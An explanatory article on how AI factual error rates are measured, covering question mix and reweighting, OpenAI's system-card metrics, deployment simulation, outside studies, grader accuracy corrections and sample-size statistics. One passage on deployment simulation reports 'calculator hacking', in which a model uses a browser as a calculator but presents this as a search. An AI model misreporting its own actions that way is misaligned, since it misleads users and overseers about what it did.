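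Kalai and colleagues describe their division of responses into right, wrong and abstained as deliberately simple, and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Tests could do this by counting hedged answers separately, divided into right and wrong. Readers could then decide whether to count a hedged false answer as an error.

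## Which questions were asked: test sets and real use

Even with a clear numerator and denominator, an error rate describes only the questions in the test. A model might get 5% of its answers wrong on one set of questions and 30% wrong on another, so the rate depends on both the model and the prompt mix (the proportions of different kinds of question in a test set or in real use).

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

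Suppose the questions fall into several kinds. If w₁ is the share of questions of the first kind and e₁ is the model's error rate on them, and so on for the other kinds, then:

Overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Model A gets 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong. Model B gets 1% and 25% wrong, so it is better at both. A's developer uses a test with 90% easy questions and 10% hard ones, which gives an overall error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. B's developer uses equal numbers of each, which gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25%, or 13%. A buyer who compared the two published figures would choose A, the worse model.

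Anyone who has the error rate for each kind of question can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of questions, much as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age when comparing countries.

| | Easy | Hard | 90% easy, 10% hard | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Model B | 1% | 25% | 3.4% | 13% |

B has a lower error rate at every mix because it is better at both kinds of question. When each model is better at one kind, which model is better overall depends on the mix. Suppose model C gets 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong, and model D gets 3% and 20% wrong. C makes fewer errors when less than a sixth of the questions are hard, and D makes fewer when more than a sixth are. A library help desk and a tax office could reasonably choose different models if one gets a larger share of hard questions than the other.

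The weights have to be in the same unit as the rate. If 10% of prompts are hard but the answers to them contain three times as many claims, hard prompts account for 25% of all claims. If the claim error rate is 30% on hard prompts and 2% on the rest, the overall claim error rate is 9%. Weighting by prompts instead of claims would give 4.8%.

Reweighting also requires test results for every kind of question in the new mix. If a test has no questions about drug doses, reweighting its results can't show how accurately a model answers them.

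### The spectrum effect

The formulas for predictive values adjust for prevalence but assume that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, explained why this assumption often fails. Some tests seemed excellent when they were new and later disappointed doctors, partly because the first studies had too narrow a range, or spectrum, of patients. Testing advanced cases inflates sensitivity, and testing healthy volunteers inflates specificity because they cause fewer false alarms than people with other illnesses.

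Suppose a cancer test detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. In a hospital where 80% of cases are advanced, the test's sensitivity is 88%. In a screening program where 20% are advanced, its sensitivity is 67%. A planner who used the hospital's sensitivity and corrected only for prevalence would expect the program to miss 12 of every 100 cancers, but it would miss 33.

Reweighting a model's benchmark error rates by topic to match real use can still give the wrong overall rate, because questions on the same topic can differ. The benchmark's medical questions may come from exams, with all the relevant details and one right answer, while patients may leave out their age or the other drugs they take. Changing the share of medical questions doesn't correct for this difference. Dividing the questions into narrower categories helps, but the surest solution is to test the model on questions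 from the people who will use it.

### Three sources of questions

Evaluators usually take their questions from hard benchmarks, from conversations that users flagged as wrong, or from samples of ordinary traffic.

Hard benchmarks such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are useful for comparing models because they use the same questions for every developer's models. The questions are deliberately difficult, since a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. Removing questions that have become too easy, as Artificial Analysis did, keeps error rates high even as models improve.

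Flagged conversations show whether a new model still makes mistakes that bothered users of earlier ones. But the selection can favor the new model. Suppose two models each get 50 out of 1,000 questions wrong, with 10 of those questions in common. If users flag all 50 of the older model's mistakes, the error rate on the flagged set is 100% for the older model and 20% for the newer one, although both rates are 5% on the full 1,000. Real models don't repeat their mistakes this consistently, and the bias is smaller if the flags come from several earlier models. People also flag only the mistakes they notice, so an invented quotation that nobody checks never enters the set.

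A single fixed factor will rarely convert a rate on hard questions into a rate for ordinary use for every model. In the example above, going from hard questions to the 90/10 mix means dividing by 6.3 for model A and by 7.4 for model B. OpenAI used a fixed factor for a bias test in its GPT-5.2 card, dividing the result by ten because it had chosen prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic.

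Samples of ordinary traffic are the most direct evidence of how often a model is wrong in use, but filtering can change the mix of questions. Ren and colleagues began with a million real conversations and kept about 48,000 that were in English, had exactly two questions and two answers, and met other conditions. They then removed groups of requests for stories and code, and took the most typical conversations from each remaining group. In the resulting sample, 60% of answers on mathematics and numbers contained a hallucination, compared with 31.4% of all answers. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the overall rate would have been different with more or less mathematics in the sample.

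### OpenAI's tests from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, OpenAI switched from measuring factual errors in ordinary traffic to measuring them in flagged conversations. The GPT-5.4 results below come from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. The others come from its system cards, including the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

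| Release | Source of prompts | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT conversations | Claims with an error; responses with a major error |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Flagged by users | Claims 33% less likely to be false; responses 18% less likely to contain any error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Changes in the accuracy of claims and in responses with an error |
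| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Responses with any error; responses that repeat the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes sets | Claims with an error; responses with any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Responses with any error; responses that repeat the flagged error |

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the flagged set "not a representative slice of all production traffic". In the Astra card, it says that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production and that readers should not treat them as production rates. A trend line from GPT-5.2's results to Astra's would therefore mix two kinds of prompts, as well as two definitions of a faulty response.

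The measure of repeated errors is even more selective, because it covers only one known mistake in each conversation. It can show that OpenAI has fixed a problem users complained about, but a model that replaced every old mistake with a new one would also get a perfect score.

For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured factual errors on three test sets: one of prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, one of flagged conversations, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

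Luna's results show that a relative improvement also depends on the mix of questions. To get an overall figure, each of the two reductions has to be weighted by its question type's share of the old model's errors, because each percentage is a reduction in those errors. If high-stakes questions had produced a tenth of GPT-5.5 Instant's errors and fact-heavy ones the rest, Luna would have cut errors by about 33% overall, and if high-stakes questions had produced half, it would have cut them by about 45%.

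According to the August card, none of its values "reflect production prevalence". That includes the values for the fact-heavy set, which comes from real traffic but represents only part of it. Readers could calculate an overall rate with the weighted sum if OpenAI also published that part's share of all conversations and the error rate on the rest.

### The settings are part of the mix

Most AI products let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers, and error rates can vary with that choice. The Astra card reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvements at very low reasoning settings. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings available in the product because these cover the vast majority of use. Astra's launch post instead gave each model's best score at any setting.

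The post also shows that headline figures can change after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening they were back to the original values. Astra's rate was therefore 66% or 79% lower than Sol's, depending on when someone read the post.

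OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That variation matters little for a 40% rate, but it is half of a 4% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation". Without the prompts and the unit, readers cannot tell what the 4.2% covers or compare it with another figure.

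### Replaying past conversations

A developer can estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message, removing the reply and everything after it.
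3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a grading model label each reply for particular kinds of misbehavior.
5. Use the share of replies with each label as the forecast, usually per 100,000 replies.
6. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results.

OpenAI tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

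Some forecast errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Changes in what people asked between one model and the next would have put the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

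The study also compared simulation with a set of challenging prompts, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about the same as chance. Williams and colleagues then fitted a formula to convert scores on the challenging prompts into real rates for GPT-5.4. Simulation's estimates were closer to the real rates than the formula's for six of nine kinds of misbehavior.

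The cases are few and concern prohibited content rather than false facts, but they are a reason for caution about test sets built from past failures. A lower error rate on flagged conversations may not mean fewer errors in ordinary use. However, assuming no change from the previous model gave a better forecast than simulation for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior.

Even a random sample leaves out part of real use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. Their method also cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations where problems are likely, then reweight the results to correct for it. For example, if 1% of conversations concern drug doses, a developer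 could take half of its sample from them to study them closely, then give them a weight of 1% in the overall rate.

Forecasts from different cards are not always comparable. In April, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies (56 per 100,000) would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 85% lower. But OpenAI had changed its method between the two cards, and it reported in July that it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models in the same way. The change also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its April forecasts.

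OpenAI has not used these tests to forecast factual errors in general. The nearest category is fabricated facts, and its grader has low precision. Factual errors are common enough that a random sample would contain many of them, so the main difficulty would be deciding which claims are false.

Outside researchers can run a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable.

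### Studies by outside organizations

Fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups also test chatbots, usually with their own questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Repetition shows whether the answers are consistent, but it does not widen the range of questions. Full Fact's staff judged the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate, but some gave outdated information or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

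In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 AI answers to news questions. The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Many of the other problems concerned sources.

Saturn, which supplies AI software to financial advisers, tested 17 current models on 121 personal finance questions, asking each question five times. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), the models failed 57% of the time. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Over half of the failures were recorded as incomplete answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers.

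The British consumer group Which? scored the accuracy of chatbots' answers to money questions. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat provably false claims about controversial news topics.

| Study | Questions | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | 22 factual and civic questions | Responses, on five criteria | Often accurate, sometimes outdated |
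| EBU and BBC | News | Responses with any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | News | Responses with a major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Saturn | 121 questions on personal finance | Responses that missed any requirement | 57% |
| Which? | Personal finance | Accuracy score | 58% to 67% |
| NewsGuard | False claims in the news | Responses that spread a false claim | 35% |

Ranking these percentages would not show whether chatbots are worse at finance than at news. Saturn counted omissions as failures, the broadcasters counted poor sourcing, and NewsGuard chose subjects on which false claims were already circulating. Reweighting the questions would not make the percentages comparable, because it can change the mix of questions but not the standard for a correct answer. Even a test made up entirely of Saturn's easiest questions, which required no calculation, would have a high failure rate,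 since the models failed 46% of them.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%, on the same questions and by the same standard. Euronews (2025) reported that the error rates in NewsGuard's test were 10% for Claude and 46% for Perplexity. These differences are evidence about the products, but only for the questions that each organization chose.

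Results can also depend on how an evaluator reaches a model. In a separate test of false claims about images, wars and other subjects, the charity Full Fact used the channel through which software developers connect to models. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated versions of Gemini, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them later. Developer-channel results may still be useful to a company building its own software on a model, but people who use a chatbot's website need a test of that website.

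## How well a measured rate is known: grader mistakes and sample size

A published error rate is an estimate, because the grader is sometimes wrong and checks only a sample of what the model writes. Both limits matter more as models improve, because real errors become rare.

### The grader as a diagnostic test

When a grader checks for false claims, its sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it clears. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity checks 10,000 claims, of which 1% are false.

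| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| **Cleared** | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The measured claim error rate is 387/10,000, or 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. Only 23% of the flags are right (90 of 387), while 99.9% of the cleared claims are true. With a less accurate model, the same grader looks much better:

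| True claim error rate | Measured rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.1% | 93% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 3% | 5.6% | 48% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |

The measured rate cannot fall below 3%, because the grader wrongly flags that share of true claims. A developer who halved the true rate from 1% to 0.5% would see the measured rate fall only from 3.9% to 3.4%. As models improve, wrongly flagged true claims come to make up most of the measured rate. Above a true rate of about 23%, the grader reports too few errors, because the false claims it misses outnumber the true claims it wrongly flags.

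The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of true claims in a response. If the grader's mistakes are independent, a response with ten true claims has a 26% chance of getting at least one false flag.

Developers often report a grader's rate of agreement with human labels, which can hide these problems. At a 1% error rate, the grader above gives the right verdict on 96.9% of claims, while a grader that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

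In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small models graded the same medical answers. Two of them agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer sent the patient for lab tests or to a specialist. But both nearly always answered no, so their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. On another question, two graders' judgments of the same answers led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. These models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, so stronger graders may do better.

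A very low measured rate is some evidence that the grader rarely flags true claims (high specificity), but no evidence that it catches most false ones (high sensitivity). The rates below 1% in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card, for example, came from a grading model with web access. That grader must have accepted about 99% of true claims or more, or its false flags alone would have pushed the rate above 1%. But if it missed half the false claims, the true rate could be twice the published one. The card's section on hallucinations gives no error rates for the grader.

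### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. The standard correction dates from 1978 and carries the names of Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. If π is the true error rate and M the measured one, the flags consist of false claims the grader caught and true claims it wrongly flagged:

M = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

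Collecting the terms that contain π gives:

M = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity)

and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (M + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087/0.87 = 1%, which is the true rate.

The weak point is the subtraction in the numerator. When errors are rare, M is only slightly larger than the share of true claims that the grader flags, so a small mistake about specificity changes the answer completely:

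| Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2.1% |
| 97% | 1.0% |
| 96% | −0.2% |

Evaluators estimate specificity from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have also labeled. If the grader wrongly flags 6 of 200 true claims, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 94% to 99%. The corrected error rate could then be anything from zero to nearly 3%.

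Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model graders and give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is specificity in the terms used here. With n claims graded, and t true and f false claims in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

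[M(1 − M)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/t + π² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/f] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side, apart from small adjustments. At low error rates, π² is tiny and most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so an evaluator should spend most of the labeling budget on true claims.

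Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labeled ones. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracy levels tested, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did at all but a few levels. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Those intervals contained the true figure 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish similar models.

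Measuring the error rate with human labels alone can take fewer labels than correcting the grader's results. In the 1% example, getting within half a percentage point takes about 6,000 human-labeled claims with the correction, even if the grader checks an unlimited number of other claims. Without the grader, it takes a random sample of only about 1,500. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, the grader would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 99% each to be worth using at that error rate. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier benchmark.

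In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend products, films and businesses, and measured how often they invented one that was not in the catalog. For Amazon toys, correcting for grader mistakes changed the range of invented titles from 49–61% to 44–65%, which is plausible. For films, where the measured rates were 0.6% to 2.7%, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

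Ravikumar blames the small number of labels, since only three of the labeled films were outside the catalog. The published figures also imply that the grader made only one mistake on the labeled films, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalog. That one mistake makes the false flag rate 2.5%, higher than three of the four measured rates.

The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing. With no flags to scale up, the formula gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the specificity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch where the grader had found none.

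### Calibration borrowed from another model

Labeling thousands of claims would be worth the effort if an evaluator could reuse the grader's sensitivity and specificity for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the true error rate changes, provided that the grader's own error rates stay the same. Those rates often change between models, because one model's false claims may be easier to recognize than another's. A medical test's sensitivity can differ between a hospital and a screening program for the same reason.

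Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The grader, Mistral Large, was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and this reversed the result:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
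| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its interval still excluded the true value. Separate calibration avoided this false precision, but its interval was too wide to be useful.

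PPI++, an improved form of "prediction-powered inference", starts with the rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's rate on the whole test and its rate on that sample. If the grader is poor, the fraction shrinks toward zero and the estimate approaches the human-labeled rate. In the biology test, PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead.

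*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a third approach, constrained maximum likelihood. Lee and colleagues object that the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI) becomes biased when the labeled sample has a different error rate from the test set. An evaluator can avoid both this bias and the need for calibration data from elsewhere by labeling a random sample of the tested model's own output.

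Statistical corrections cannot make a poor grader accurate. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these are low or differ between models.

### An audit of cardiology answers

Few evaluators check their grader's verdicts one by one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did so for every claim their grader flagged. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and checked them against passages from four European heart guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of finding the passages. They then audited all 606 flags by hand, and a doctor confirmed those they judged to be real errors:

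| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the guideline contradicts the claim | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

More than half of the flags were wrong by the study's standard. Even if claims from other guideline versions were counted as errors, only 53% of the flags would be correct.

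The grader also missed errors. The doctor reviewed 100 claims that the grader had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 missed errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a 95% interval of 95 to 963.

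These figures give the grader a sensitivity of roughly 39% and a specificity of roughly 98%. The measured error rate is 4.1% (606 flags out of 14,880 claims), while the estimated true rate is 4.9%. The two rates are close only because the 322 false flags partly offset the roughly 450 missed errors. A grader can therefore produce a nearly correct overall rate even when it is unreliable at identifying which claims are wrong. The interval for the true rate is also wide, from about 2.5% to 8.4%.

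A second grader, GPT-5.4, was of limited help because it repeated many of the first grader's mistakes. It reviewed the same flags and agreed with 82% of the correct ones, but also with 113 of the 235 wrong ones. If the two graders made unrelated mistakes, it would have agreed with only about nine of the wrong flags, since it disputed just 3.7% of the claims that the first grader had accepted. Keeping only the flags that both graders supported would raise the share of correct ones from 47% to 61%, but would lose 50 real errors.

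False flags can also create errors when a system acts on them. This system rewrote each flagged claim, and 15 of 75 distinct true claims that the grader had wrongly flagged became false.

### Detectors tested on half-false data

Companies and publishers also use graders to detect individual false statements in real text. Researchers usually test these detectors on datasets in which about half the examples are false, so that there are plenty of both true and false examples. The share of flags that are correct in these tests does not apply to text with few errors.

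*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented citations in scientific papers. In its main test set, 54% of the citations were fake, while the paper gives about 2% as a realistic rate for conference submissions. The last two columns below are calculated from the two rates before them.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Real citations flagged | Flags that are right, 54% fake | Flags that are right, 2% fake |
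|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

If 200 of 10,000 citations were fake, GPT-5.1 would flag about 167 of the fakes and 4,000 real references. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest F1 score of the twelve language models in the main comparison. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the share of fakes caught. When 2% of citations are fake, Gemini has the highest precision of any independent tool, although it misses half the fakes. A conference choosing by F1 would pick a tool that wrongly flags far more real references.

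Specificity can also drop in use. On papers published after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real citations, up from 41%. Changing only the prompt's wording moved the models' false flag rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues got better results by sending citations to a language model only when a database checker could not decide. The best version caught 99% of fake citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. If 2% of citations were fake, only about a third of its flags would be correct, and that figure is optimistic because they developed the database checker alongside the test.

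Other detectors show the same pattern on real text. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on peer reviews with artificial errors. On 1,161 authentic reviews, it caught all 20 that contained real hallucinations, but only about 7% of its flags were right. Ren and colleagues tested six language models as detectors on their sample of real conversations. The best F1 score was 64%, compared with about 48% for flagging every response.

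Besides low prevalence, a detector's flags can be mostly wrong because it is used on text unlike the text it was designed for. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two existing detectors on the replies of legal chatbots. Both caught at least 97% of hallucinations, but only 28% and 31% of their flags were correct. They often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which are rare in the single question-and-answer pairs they were designed for.

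A detector's training data can also bias its results. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector reported too many hallucinations where they were rare, after training on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations. Another detector, trained mostly on text with few hallucinations, reported too few. A buyer should therefore ask for a detector's false flag rate on ordinary text from the intended use.

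Measuring very rare behavior requires a grader with even higher specificity. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that its grader for fabricated facts "is known to have lower precision" (another name for positive predictive value). Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies contain a fabrication, and that a grader catches 90% of them and correctly passes 99.9% of the other replies. It flags 9 fabrications and about 100 replies without one, so 8% of its flags are right. If fabrications doubled, the measured rate would rise by only 8%. OpenAI grades the old and new models the same way, so a constant number of false flags cancels out of the difference between their rates but still affects the percentage change.

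### Claims that come in clusters

Even with a perfect grader, a sample gives only an approximate rate. If n claims are independent and a share p are false, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the measured rate. For a 5% error rate in 8,000 claims, that is about ±0.5 percentage points.

Because errors cluster, each further claim from the same response adds less information. Let m be the number of claims per response and ρ, as before, the correlation between two of them. The variance of the number of errors in a response has m terms of p(1 − p), one for each claim, and m(m − 1) terms of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. The total is:

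m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 8 claims per response and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 7 × 0.3, or 3.1. So 8,000 clustered claims give about the same precision as 8,000 / 3.1, or about 2,600, independent ones. The margin of error is ±0.8 points instead of ±0.5.

An evaluator can get more from the same work by checking fewer claims in more responses:

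| 8,000 claims, chosen as | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from each of 1,000 responses | 3.1 | 2,600 |
| 4 from each of 2,000 responses | 1.9 | 4,200 |
| 2 from each of 4,000 responses | 1.3 | 6,200 |
| 1 from each of 8,000 responses | 1 | 8,000 |

A response never provides more information about the error rate than 1/ρ independent claims would (3.3 here), however many claims it contains. The claims must be chosen at random from each response, since the first few may be more accurate than the rest.

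The same formula applies to comparisons between models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 4%, an evaluator needs about 6,700 independent claims from each model. With 8 claims per response and ρ = 0.3, the evaluator needs about 21,000 claims, or 2,600 responses, from each. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this number, because hard prompts then affect both.

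A cluster can span more than one response. In the cardiology audit, the 606 flags came from repeated runs on the same questions and covered only 160 distinct claims. True hallucinations made up 47% of the flags but 37% of the distinct claims (59 of 160). Treating the 606 flags as independent would give an interval of about ±4 points, about half as wide as it should be.

When clusters differ in size, evaluators can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and records how much the result varies. Each draw must take a whole cluster. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often points from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redrew 82 whole papers and also varied the grader's sensitivity (measured from 61 correct verdicts out of 70) and specificity (91 out of 94). The resulting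 interval accounts for both clustering and uncertainty about the grader.

Testing many categories also risks false findings. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested each behavior for change at the 10% significance level and did not adjust for the number of behaviors. At that threshold, up to about one in ten unchanged behaviors would appear to have changed.

### When a test finds no errors

A test that finds no errors does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

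(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3.0 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

A developer needs about 300,000 independent cases with no error to support a claim of "under 1 in 100,000", a form of error rate that at least one company has advertised. With one error, the requirement rises to about 474,000. If the cases are claims grouped 8 to a response with ρ = 0.3, the error-free requirement, estimated using the design effect, is roughly 930,000 claims instead of 300,000.

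The rule also assumes that the grader would have found any errors. If the grader catches 90% of errors, the developer needs about 333,000 cases. If it catches only 39%, the rate estimated from the cardiology audit, the developer needs about 770,000. Even a grader that clears 99.9% of true claims would wrongly flag about 300 of 300,000, and people would have to check each one before the developer could report no errors.

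OpenAI estimated the real rates of rare misbehavior from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. If a behavior had appeared in none of them and the grader had missed nothing, its true rate could still have been as high as 1.5 in 100,000. A behavior with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would have had a 37% chance of not appearing in the 100,000 WildChat conversations.

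## Serious errors and missing facts

Most factual error rates count every error once, whatever its consequences. If a model writes up a doctor's appointment and gets the patient's middle initial and a drug dose wrong, the two errors count equally, even though the wrong initial is a nuisance and the wrong dose could injure the patient.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a similar range when they audited three commercial "scribes", AI products that draft a doctor's note from a consultation. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another recorded half the dose of paracetamol the doctor had specified. A low average error rate is not very reassuring in the second case because, as Masimov and colleagues point out, one wrong threshold or drug class can change a clinical decision.

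### Three ways to allow for severity

Suppose two models each write 1,000 notes containing 10,000 claims. Doctors class an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 300 | 100 |
| Major errors | 10 | 20 |
| Claim error rate, all errors | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Claim error rate, major errors only | 0.1% | 0.2% |

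The simplest remedy is to publish a separate rate for each class, as in the table, where B makes far fewer errors overall but twice as many major ones. OpenAI's response error rate for GPT-5 similarly counted only major errors. With separate rates, nobody has to decide how many wrong initials equal one wrong dose, but there is no overall ranking when each model is better on one of the rates. Errors within a class still count equally, so a dose of twice the correct amount counts the same as one of ten times the correct amount.

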